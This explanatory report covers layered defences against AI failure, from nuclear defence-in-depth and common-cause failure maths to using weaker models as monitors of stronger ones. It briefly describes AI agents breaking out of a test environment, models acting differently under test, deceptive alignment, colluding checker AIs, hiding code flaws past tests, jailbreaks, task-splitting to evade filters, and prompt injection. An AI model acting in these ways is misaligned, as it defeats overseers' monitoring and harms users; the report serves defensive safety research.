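# Layered defences against AI failure: weaker models as monitors, hardened systems, pandemic preparation and backup for essential services

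## What layered defence is and which AI failures it is meant to limit

Defence-in-depth means using several safeguards, or layers, against the same harm, so that the harm occurs only if all of them fail. Some layers are technical, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers from an AI model, and others are social, such as a national stockpile of vaccines. The approach is well established in fields where a failure can kill people, including nuclear power, aviation and chemical manufacturing. AI developers and governments have adopted it because they do not expect any single AI safeguard to work every time. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, found that in fields with layered defences, failure does great damage, the systems have many interacting parts, and nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. They argued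 that the most advanced AI systems share these features.

### Five levels at a nuclear plant

The most exact version of the idea comes from nuclear engineering. In *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that issues nuclear safety standards, described five levels of protection, each of which comes into play when the one before it fails.

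| Level | Aim | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and equipment failure | Cautious design, proven materials, trained operators |
| 2 | Detect a fault and return the plant to normal | Automatic limits on reactor power, pressure and temperature; regular inspection |
| 3 | Control an accident that the designers planned for, such as a broken coolant pipe | Dedicated safety systems that protect the reactor core |
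| 4 | Control a severe accident that exceeds the design | Emergency cooling from any available fresh water; protection of the containment building |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from radioactive material that has escaped | Sheltering, evacuation, control of foodstuffs |

Early nuclear practice had only three levels, roughly the first three rows of the table. Engineers extended the scheme after studying severe accidents, including the 1979 core melt at Three Mile Island. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 drew attention to emergency planning outside the plant. The IAEA kept the five levels in *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), which takes account of the Fukushima Daiichi accident. There, the IAEA noted that a plant's operator does not fully control level 5, since local, regional and national authorities carry out much of an off-site emergency plan. Similarly, AI developers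 can train and monitor a model, but they do not run hospitals or water systems.

Prevention comes before the other levels, because once a plant leaves its normal state, it performs worse and mitigation becomes less predictable. A failure at one level must not spread to the next, so designers place duplicate systems apart and use different kinds of equipment for the same job. The IAEA also ruled in 1996 that having several protections does not justify running a plant while one of them is missing, and that accident-management plans may not excuse a poor design. Both rules are meant to keep people from neglecting one layer because there are others behind it.

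### Swiss cheese

The other common picture of layered defence is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and the holes are its weaknesses. A hazard causes harm only when it passes through holes in every slice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI to which experts from more than 30 countries contributed, includes a diagram of this kind. The report uses infectious disease as an everyday example, since vaccines, masks and hand-washing each let some infections through but together cut the risk substantially.

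Layered defence against AI failure needs some defences that can all act at once, like the slices of cheese, and others that act in sequence, like the nuclear levels. A chatbot may have safety training, filters on incoming requests and outgoing answers, and a program that monitors the conversation, all working on the same exchange within seconds. An offline backup or a vaccine stockpile becomes useful only later, when those defences have failed.

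Having many layers of defence may give little protection if one event or flaw can defeat several of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Ee and colleagues describe an example from 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion.

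### Four kinds of AI failure

An AI model is a computer program, usually trained on large amounts of data, that turns inputs into outputs such as text or code. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools over many steps, for example by editing files, using websites or passing work to other agents. Both can fail, and the failures that concern governments and developers fall into four kinds.

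In deliberate misuse, a person uses a working model to do harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports steep growth in such incidents, particularly in cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. It also reports that models now outscore experts with doctorates on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge relevant to misuse, and that users can consistently get round the models' safeguards.

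An agent can also act outside its authority without anyone wanting it to. It may open confidential files, delete data or attack a system nobody told it to touch. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Such actions are hard to defend against because the agent often has legitimate access to the systems it damages.

A more ordinary failure is plain error, in which the agent stays within its permissions and pursues the right task but gets it wrong. Agents with good test scores can still fail this way. Casper and Mindermann describe consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and the real tasks they perform reliably. The harm depends less on the error itself than on how many people rely on the result and how long it takes someone to notice.

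The remaining kind of failure is the sudden loss of an AI service. A supplier's outage, a cyberattack or a decision to withdraw a model can leave an organisation without a tool its work depends on. Monitoring the model's outputs does not help, because the model has produced nothing harmful. The organisation needs a fallback, meaning another way to provide the service, often by hand.

These differences help explain the confusion over the term "AI resilience". The trade publication ITPro collected the views of more than 50 specialists for its article *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, and they could not agree on a definition. Backup firms meant restoring a system after an agent had corrupted it. Security teams meant controlling the agent's identity and access, and infrastructure teams meant not depending on a single model. Many of these specialists sell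 products and so have a reason to define the term around what they offer, but they were also describing different failures.

One kind of failure can lead to another. In prompt injection, an attacker misuses an agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, which may cause the agent to act outside its authority. Switching off the agent then causes a loss of service. Slow changes, such as the effect of AI on employment, don't fit these categories well, and Bengio and colleagues expect layered defence to do less about them.

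### Why developers expect some safeguards to fail

The main evidence comes from attempts to defeat existing protections. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users look for "jailbreaks", inputs that get past the refusal. One project gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers respond with adversarial training, which trains models on known attacks, but attackers keep producing new ones. The success rate of attacks has been falling but remains relatively high. Some attacks work because each safeguard checks only part of what a user does. A user can split a harmful task into several innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations, so that a filter checking any one conversation finds nothing to block.

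Testing before release has become less reliable because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. Some problems also appear only after release, when a model interacts with tools, people and institutions in combinations that testers didn't try.

Casper and Mindermann conclude that advanced AI should be expected to cause some incidents even with safeguards. Their document treats societal resilience as a separate area of research for the first time. It drew on more than 100 contributors, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind who took part in a personal capacity. Bengio and colleagues found that several developers' published safety frameworks refer to defence-in-depth. This is evidence that those companies plan to use layers, but outsiders can learn little from it about how often each company thinks its own layers will fail.

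Open-weight models strengthen the case for layered defence. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. Researchers and small firms can then study and adapt the model on their own machines, but users can also retrain it to remove its refusals, without the developer monitoring them. A hosting site can take the file down, but nobody can recall the copies. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a stronger protection. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it resisted harmful retraining ten times better than defences that developers added afterwards. Casper and Mindermann put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. A protection that works only while a developer controls the model will therefore protect society only for a limited time.

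For models that developers do control, they hope to get much of their protection from monitors, which are models or programs that read another system's actions or outputs and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. A monitor may also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers or acts, although that reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. Simple monitors look for forbidden words or unusual network traffic. Judging whether an agent's code hides something harmful takes more understanding, so the monitor for that task is usually another AI model.

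The second model may be no safer than the first. Developers call a model "trusted" when they judge it unlikely to cause or conceal serious harm, usually because it is weaker and they have tested it better, but this judgement can be mistaken. Casper and Mindermann list the use of humans together with relatively trusted weaker systems to watch stronger ones as an open research problem. They also caution that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing models, meaning whether they reliably behave as their developers intend.

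### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

Layered defence includes both safeguards on the model and societal resilience, which is the capacity of a society's institutions, services and infrastructure to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. Bengio and colleagues sort protective measures by these four functions. Resisting means acting before a shock to make it less likely or less severe, absorbing means keeping critical functions going during it, recovering means restoring normal service, and adapting means changing the system so that the next shock does less damage.

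| Function | Example against AI-enabled cyberattacks | Example against AI-enabled biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Multi-factor authentication, which demands more than a password | Synthesis screening: checks on orders for made-to-order DNA, and on the people who place them |
| Absorb | Division of a network into segments, so that an infection stays in one part | Early detection networks, contact tracing and quarantine |
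| Recover | Restoration from backups that have no connection to the network | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment |
| Adapt | Incident reports to a body that can pass on the lessons | Stronger international rules on biosecurity |

One measure may serve more than one function. Nearly all of these examples predate advanced AI, and there is little evidence that they work against AI-driven shocks. They also depend on one another. For example, after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because damage to roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work.

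### One failure, followed through the layers

Suppose a water utility uses an AI agent to maintain the software in its operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. While fixing a minor fault, the agent rewrites the program that controls chemical dosing at a treatment works, and the new program misreads a sensor. Each layer of defence would have a specific role in this case.

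The first layer is the developer's training, which would have to make the agent stop when a repair began to affect live equipment, in a plant unlike any in its training data. The second is the utility's access rules. Under the principle of least privilege, one of ten that Casper and Mindermann set out for managing agents, the agent would have only the access its task required, so it could edit a test copy of the program but not the live one. An agent in a closed environment can do less useful work, and a short-staffed utility may loosen these limits to get repairs done sooner.

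If the agent does have live access, a trusted model acting as monitor would have to read the new code and raise an alarm before the code ran. If the agent had simply made a mistake, its chain of thought would show no harmful intent, so the monitor would have to find the fault in the code itself, which requires knowledge of that particular plant. An engineer might then have to approve the change. People tend to accept what an automated system proposes (automation bias), and an engineer who has approved hundreds of sound changes may not read the next one closely.

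Once the faulty program runs, the remaining defences have to limit the damage. A separate limit on the dosing pump, which the agent could not change, would have to cap the amount of chemical added, whatever dose the software set. Network segments would have to keep the corrupted program from reaching other treatment works. Staff would have to notice the readings, disconnect the agent and run the plant by hand while stored water maintained the supply. If unsafe water had already left the works, public authorities would have to warn households and supply them by other means, similar to the level 5 response outside a nuclear plant.

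Recovery requires a clean copy of the software that the agent could not alter. If the agent introduced the fault weeks earlier, the utility's recent backups will contain it too. Adapting would mean that the utility reports what happened, other utilities using the same agent check their plants, and the developer corrects the agent.

If the failure had a different cause, different layers would matter. An attacker who had hijacked the agent would probably target the monitor and the backups too. If the agent had simply become unavailable, the monitor would have nothing to detect, and the outcome would depend on whether enough staff still knew how to maintain the system without the agent.

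### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A reactor has three functions that must never stop: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat and confining radioactive material. Designers can choose a set of representative accidents, such as a broken pipe, and show that the safety systems cope with each. A general-purpose model has no comparable short list of functions or accidents. Ee and colleagues observe that its capabilities, uses and risks are hard to identify in full, and developers differ widely in how they build and protect their systems. Evidence that a layer works for one model in one setting may not apply to another model or setting.

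The IAEA relies on most reactor accidents developing slowly enough for staff to diagnose the plant and restore what has failed, but an AI agent can take many actions before a person has read the first alarm. Unlike equipment faults, jailbreaks are also deliberate, and the people attempting them search for the weakest point in a system. AI developers have no general equivalent of the nuclear rule against running with one protection missing. Most of their risk management remains voluntary, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its protections.

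The part of nuclear practice that is hardest to transfer to AI is estimating how likely each failure is, which engineers do to supplement their design rules. They can measure failure rates when the levels of defence are independent, because each component then needs only moderate reliability and fails often enough to count. When levels are few or share weaknesses, each must be so reliable that there are almost no failures to count. Even for reactors, the IAEA named software reliability, common-cause effects and some kinds of human error as difficult to quantify. AI safeguards consist largely of software, and developers often replace the models beneath them, so a failure rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor. Casper and Mindermann list estimating the joint success of several AI controls as an open research problem.

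## Working out how much protection several layers give

Estimating how much protection several layers give together takes four steps. The analyst lists the layers that could stop a particular harm, estimates how often each one fails, lists what the layers have in common, and then recalculates how often they would all fail at once. Skipping the third step can make the answer wrong by a factor of millions.

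### If the layers fail independently

Two layers are independent if the failure of one gives no information about whether the other has failed. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate chances. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the layers are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. A single layer that failed 1% of the time would let harm through a hundred million times as often. If the ten layers are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so they protect no better than one layer.

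Multiplying failure rates works only for layers that could each stop the harm alone. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) illustrate this in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* with a simulated AI assistant for an insurance company, using failure rates they chose rather than measured. A malicious instruction typed into the assistant gets past the model's own training 40% of the time, a filter on incoming requests 30% of the time and a filter on outgoing answers 50% of the time, so it gets past all three 6% of the time. The same three layers let through 42% of instructions hidden in documents the assistant retrieves, largely because the incoming filter does not check those documents. They let through every request for a file the user has no right to read, because only access controls on the files can stop those requests.

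The analyst therefore needs a separate list of layers for each kind of harm. Adding layers also increases false alarms, even as it reduces misses. In the insurance example, the two filters together wrongly block 4.9% of harmless requests.

Testing can establish a layer's failure rate only down to a level set by the number of tests. As a rule of thumb, if a layer passes *n* tests without failing, its true failure rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). So 300 clean tests support a claim of 1%, while a claim of one in ten billion would need 30 billion tests. An organisation could run fewer tests by testing a few layers separately and multiplying their failure rates, but this assumes that the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argued that experiments can't show this for separately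 written programs at such low rates. Very small figures for joint failure nearly always rest on an untested assumption of independence.

### Allowing for a shared cause

Reliability engineers have a simple correction, the beta-factor model. It divides each layer's failures into two parts. A share β (beta) comes from a common cause that defeats every layer at once, and the remaining failures happen independently. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, the chance that they all fail is approximately:

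βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a common cause that disables every layer at once (β = 0.1). The common cause then occurs in 1% of cases, and each layer fails by itself in another 9%. Two layers fail together about 1.8% of the time (1% + 9% × 9%), compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Three layers fail together about 1.07% of the time, compared with 0.1%. Adding more layers can't bring the figure below the 1% due to the common cause.

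| Number of layers, each failing 10% of the time | Independent (β = 0) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.10% | 1.00% | 5.00% |

Even when the layers share only one failure in a hundred, ten of them fail together ten million times as often as they would if they failed independently. The table also shows when to stop adding layers. With three layers and a β of 0.1, adding a fourth lowers the joint failure rate from 1.07% to 1.01%. Keeping three layers and halving β lowers it to 0.59%, and making each of the three twice as reliable lowers it to 0.51% if β stays at 0.1.

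The value of β is hard to estimate. Watson and Edwards (1979), in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems*, studied the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and reported that engineers generally had trouble assessing how much shared failures reduced reliability. Those industries had years of equipment records, but AI safeguards have a much shorter history, so an analyst would have to try several values of β and see whether the decision changes.

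The model also assumes that a common cause defeats every layer, when a real one may defeat only some of them. It treats the common cause as a chance event, which fits equipment failure better than deliberate attack. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that filters may share a blind spot for particular languages, such as Telugu written in Latin script. Suppose that one attack in ten uses such a script and gets past all three of the insurer's layers, while the rest succeed 6% of the time. The overall success rate is then 15.4%. Once attackers discover the gap, they will all use it, and the rate will approach 100%. For deliberate attacks, an average over past cases may therefore be a very poor guide to future risk, and the analyst should look at the worst shared weakness that an attacker could find.

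### How often separate defences fail together

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several people write separate programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The method improves reliability as much as its proponents hoped only if the programs make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large experiment that tested whether they do.

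Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs, nine at one and 18 at the other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a separate program they had good reason to trust.

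Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

By these counts, the average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, and an average pair failed together on about 13. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for a pair would have been 0.4. A second program therefore cut failures roughly fiftyfold, rather than almost two-thousandfold. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one test, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. The beta-factor model, in which a common cause makes every program fail, would have been too pessimistic about this system.

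The programs failed together because the programmers found the same parts of the problem hard. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in mathematics but goes wrong on a computer with limited precision. Several forgot one of the two ways that three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson judged that neither mistake came from the specification. Roughly half the faults they found involved two or more programs. The shared faults they analysed all occurred at both universities, so using separate institutions had not prevented them.

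The experiment covered one problem with short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other software. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The question has become practical again because AI models can now write many versions of a program cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with this, although versions written by similar models may well share mistakes too.

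Shared weaknesses can be much easier to see in physical systems. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the external power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which needed electricity to cool its reactors. The tsunami that followed flooded the site. Tokai University (2025) lists twelve emergency diesel generators across the plant's six units, eleven of which stopped. If each generator had a one in a hundred chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of those eleven all failing would have been one in 10²².

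Flooding was the generators' common cause of failure. According to Law in Action's *Unthinkable*, the generator room was lower and closer to sea level than at other Japanese plants, and water also reached some of the batteries that backed up the generators. A news report on the IAEA's findings, republished by ICSF, adds that the operator had not protected the generators, the battery rooms or the switchgear (the equipment that routes electricity) against flooding by a tsunami. Using batteries as well as generators helped little because both were in places that could flood. Before the accident, the operator had also received higher estimates of possible tsunami heights but had taken no interim measures. It could therefore have identified the common cause in advance, as the third step of the procedure requires.

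### Training methods that share weaknesses

For AI, Dung and Mai tried to carry out that third step on paper. They took seven techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend, and asked which of seven conditions would give each technique a real chance of failing. They call these conditions failure modes:

- Developers are unwilling to pay for the technique, usually because it makes the model less capable.
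- AI capabilities become extreme or improve in a sudden jump.
- The model learns early in its training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims (deceptive alignment).
- AI systems that should check one another collude instead.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely (emergent misalignment).
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
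- The model behaves well in training but dangerously in situations that the training did not cover.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the kinds they rate highly | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another AI model does some or all of the rating, following written rules | 6 |
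| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor provides the training examples for a stronger model | 6 |
| AI debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judge picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find patterns inside the model linked to ideas such as honesty, and change them | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and answers questions but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
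| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, a model learns from the combined result, and the process repeats | 2 |

The first three techniques in the table are the easiest to add, but they share almost all their failure modes because they all use ratings or examples to adjust a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. If the model has learned to deceive by that stage, it can give the answers that earn good ratings. If the supervisor cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, all three techniques train the model to behave wrongly. The only difference Dung and Mai record among them is that human feedback leaves no AI evaluator for the model to collude with. Developers who use all three may therefore gain little protection from the second and third.

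Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the failure modes because they depart from the usual training process, but they are much more expensive or perform much worse. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since each covers most of the other's weaknesses, though they knew of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general model. The main remaining weakness of the combination is dangerous behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

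The comparison is a useful list of things to check, but it can't supply a value for β because its entries are yes-or-no judgements without probabilities. Dung and Mai call it exploratory, and some entries are inconsistent with their text. For example, they mark iterated amplification in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Techniques with different failure modes may also fail together if the conditions that cause those failures tend to occur at the same time. For instance, a model that deceives its developers might also be more likely to collude.

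The seven techniques all try to shape the model itself. Dung and Mai set aside monitoring, safety tests and wider social measures, but suggest that these are promising additions because they differ so much from the seven techniques. Their result is a reason to doubt a defence made up only of training methods. It doesn't show whether a monitor shares the weaknesses of the model it watches. Backups such as a water utility's manual controls would work the same way however the model was trained.

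### When an extra layer reduces safety

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra protection can make a system less safe. The beta-factor model doesn't allow for this, because in it another layer may be nearly useless but never does harm. Sagan was writing about proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he described three ways this could backfire.

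An added part may itself cause a shared failure. In Sagan's example, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes at length, a spare aircraft engine can keep the plane flying, but it can also explode and destroy the other engines. He assumed that 40% of engine failures do this. If each engine fails 10% of the time (far more often than a real one), a plane with one engine is lost in 10% of cases. A second engine reduces this to 8.2%, but a third raises it to 11.5% and a fourth to 15.1%, because each adds another engine that could explode while the benefit of one more spare soon becomes tiny. According to Sagan, Boeing used this type of analysis when it chose two engines for its 777 instead of three or more.

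Safety equipment has itself caused accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* describes how designers of the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan added metal guides beneath the core, topped with a thin zirconium lining, to spread out molten fuel in a meltdown. In 1966 a piece of this equipment broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. An AI monitor could create a similar risk if it needed access to passwords or live controls, because an attacker who took over the monitor would gain that access too.

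Sagan's second concern was that people make less effort when they expect others to do the job, which he called social shirking. This can happen with guards but not with pumps, because guards know about each other. He illustrated it with guards who are each 75% effective when alone and lose 15 percentage points for every colleague added. Two guards together are then 84% effective, but four are only 76% effective and six provide no protection.

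These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate of shirking. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) changed the assumption so that each new guard reduced colleagues' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, instead of by a fixed 15 points. The group's effectiveness then peaks at roughly 92% with about five guards and declines slowly as more are added. With a reduction of 5%, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there well beyond a dozen guards. Bunn noted that no public data showed which curve was right. He added that larger groups might work better because guards who think they can win are less likely to run away, and because a bigger force can require two people to be present for every critical task. He proposed measuring the effect in exercises with mock attackers.

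The third danger is that people take more risk because they trust the backup. Sagan's main example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after launch in January 1986. A joint in one of its booster rockets had two sealing rings, the second a backup in case the first leaked. Managers at the rocket's manufacturer wanted to postpone the launch because of unusually cold weather. They changed their minds after an official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold had made both rings less resilient. The case also supports other readings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whom Sagan was arguing against, put more weight on rules and habits at NASA that had made risky operations seem acceptable unless someone could prove otherwise.

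*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested the three ideas in a computer simulation of a guard force. Security got worse when each new recruit might be an infiltrator and the organisation could not speed up its vetting. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Extra risk-taking did not cause a decline by itself, but it left less margin when something else went wrong. The simulation took its mechanisms from Sagan, so it shows that they could produce these results under certain conditions, but not how common those conditions are.

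In *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004), the engineer George Apostolakis objected that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security. In Ghaffarzadegan's summary, one guard may be unable to do the whole job, so a second guard is not a spare in the way that a second generator is. A similar doubt applies to many AI safeguards, including the filters in the insurance example that could not detect certain attacks.

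### Choosing which layer to add

As at nuclear plants, the main remedy for shared failures is to make layers different and keep them apart. Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for ways several parts could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the parts different enough. The 27 student programs were written by different people but were not deliberately made different, and many of their faults overlapped.

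To apply the full procedure to the water utility whose AI agent rewrites the chemical dosing program, suppose three layers could stop a dangerous change: an AI monitor that reviews the code, an engineer who approves it, and a separate limit on the dosing pump. Suppose each layer fails to stop 10% of dangerous changes (all these figures are invented). If the layers were independent, 0.1% of dangerous changes would get through all three.

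The next step is to identify what the layers share. The monitor and the engineer might both rely on a test report that the agent wrote. If half of each one's misses come from reports that mislead both, β for that pair is 0.5, and they fail together 5.25% of the time. The pump limit does not use the report, so a dangerous change gets through all three layers in about 0.53% of cases, five times the first estimate.

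Adding a second AI monitor that reads the same report would reduce the figure only to 0.50%. If the utility instead gave the engineer test results from a separate system, and β for the pair fell to 0.1, the figure would drop to 0.18% without a new layer. Both calculations assume that the pump limit is separate from the other layers. If the agent could also change that limit, a single bad instruction might defeat all three layers.

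## Choosing a weaker AI model to check a stronger one

A developer could monitor its most capable model with a second copy of that model or with a weaker one. The copy would understand the work as well as any available checker, but would have every flaw of the original, including any tendency to deceive. A weaker model is easier to trust because it is less able to do or hide serious harm and has a longer track record. It may also be good enough, because checking work is often easier than producing it.

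Researchers call this area scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. A developer first has to ask whether a weaker model can check the task at all. If one can, the developer decides which models it trusts, measures how many known failures each candidate catches and how far each candidate's mistakes overlap with the stronger model's, and sets the capability gap at which it will replace the checker.

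### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

Testing code is a clear case where checking work is easier than doing it. Writing a program that calculates tax correctly for every kind of household takes skill, but a computer can run the program on a thousand sample households and compare the results with the right answers in seconds, so the checker doesn't need to be able to write the program.

But tests cover only the cases someone thought of. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) asked AI models to hide a flaw in a program that would still pass all its original tests. More capable models produced such programs more often. A monitor that relied on the tests alone would have approved these programs, so a monitor must also read the code, which takes more ability.

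*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared how much checking helped on nine types of problem, using 37 models as solvers and many of them as checkers. Checking helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. A Sudoku is hard to solve but quick to check, since each row, column and box must contain every digit once. Checking helped less with questions about science or general knowledge, because recognising a wrong answer takes much the same knowledge as giving the right one.

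Judging a research plan is harder still. Suppose a strong model proposes a year of experiments on how to make AI systems safer. The checker has nothing to run, and the plan's faults may become clear only after the year ends. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives several reasons why people may miss errors in research by AI models. The models make different kinds of mistakes from human researchers, and training on human approval favours work that looks correct. Models can also produce more research than reviewers have time to read carefully. The results may also share a flaw, so a reviewer who counts five experiments as five separate pieces of evidence becomes too confident.

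A weaker model can still check parts of the plan, such as whether the cited papers exist and the statistics are right. But a developer should not treat its approval as good evidence that the plan asks the right question.

### Deciding which models to trust

A developer can trust a model because it is unable to do serious harm or because it has behaved well. Inability is easier to show. If a model fails tests of hacking and long-term planning even when experts help it, the developer has some reason to think it could not carry out or hide a complicated attack. A more capable model might pass those tests, so the developer would have to rely on its behaviour, which can change from one situation to another.

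A model needs repeated tests to establish a good record. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports that AI agents run eight times on each of 20 tasks did damage only intermittently, so a single test of each task would often have missed it. If a model does something harmful on 10% of runs, even eight runs miss the problem 43% of the time.

In the same experiments, the more capable models did damage on fewer tasks, although the models also differed in developer and training. A weaker model may therefore be less able to scheme but more likely to break something by accident, which is a reason to give a monitor read-only access to files.

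Broader behavioural tests may help predict trouble. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a behavioural score that correlated with failures in four areas, including covert scheming and working with other agents to evade limits. Across scenarios within each area, the correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. Such a score could help a developer rule out bad candidates, but it accounts for only roughly 25% to 40% of the variation in failures (the square of the correlations).

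The result also depends on which model judges the candidate. In *RAudit* (2026), a weaker AI judge classed Claude 3.5 Sonnet as discerning when it faced criticism, while a stronger judge classed it as sycophantic, meaning too ready to give way. The choice of judge changed the classification of three of the five models compared. A developer that uses one weak model to certify another may get false reassurance.

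### Measuring what the checker catches

The next step is to give each candidate a set of known failures mixed with sound work. The simplest score is the share of cases it judges correctly, but this can mislead. If 70% of an agent's work is sound, a checker that approved everything would score 70% without catching any failures.

Lu and colleagues therefore measured how much better the approved work was than the work as a whole. Suppose 70 of 100 pieces of work are sound, and a checker approves 90% of the sound pieces and 40% of the faulty ones. It approves 63 sound pieces and 12 faulty ones, so 84% of what it approves is sound, a gain of 14 percentage points. If it approved 80% of the faulty pieces instead, the gain would fall to about two points. Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 pairs of solvers and checkers, letting the solver retry up to ten times until the checker approved an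 answer. The measure predicted the actual improvement well.

Serious failures are rare, so a developer has to test a safety monitor on a collection of past incidents and artificially planted failures. A small collection leaves a lot of uncertainty about the monitor's detection rate. If a monitor catches 45 out of 50 known failures, its measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. It could be lower still for kinds of failure that the collection leaves out.

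Weaker checkers also raise false alarms. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used some models' answers to multiple-choice questions as the standard for marking others. These judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked a right answer as wrong whenever they had got the question wrong. They overrated less accurate models, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. Kim and colleagues recommended checking each pair of judge and model against known correct answers, since a judge's error rate with one model may not apply to another.

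### Measuring whether the models make the same mistakes

A monitor gives little protection if it misses exactly the errors that the stronger model makes. Simple agreement between the two models is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracy would show:

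CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA is 0 when two models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 when they agree completely. Two unrelated models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would both be right on 64% of questions (80% × 80%). They would both be wrong on 4%, and would pick the same one of the three wrong options on a third of those, so chance agreement is about 65%. If two models with this accuracy agree on 85% of questions, their CAPA is 0.57. For two models that are each 90% accurate, chance agreement is about 81%, so agreeing on 85% of questions gives a CAPA of only 0.20.

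CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Two models that are split 51 to 49 between the same two answers are very similar, even if they choose different ones. A simpler measure that records only whether each answer was right would count two models as similar when they made different mistakes.

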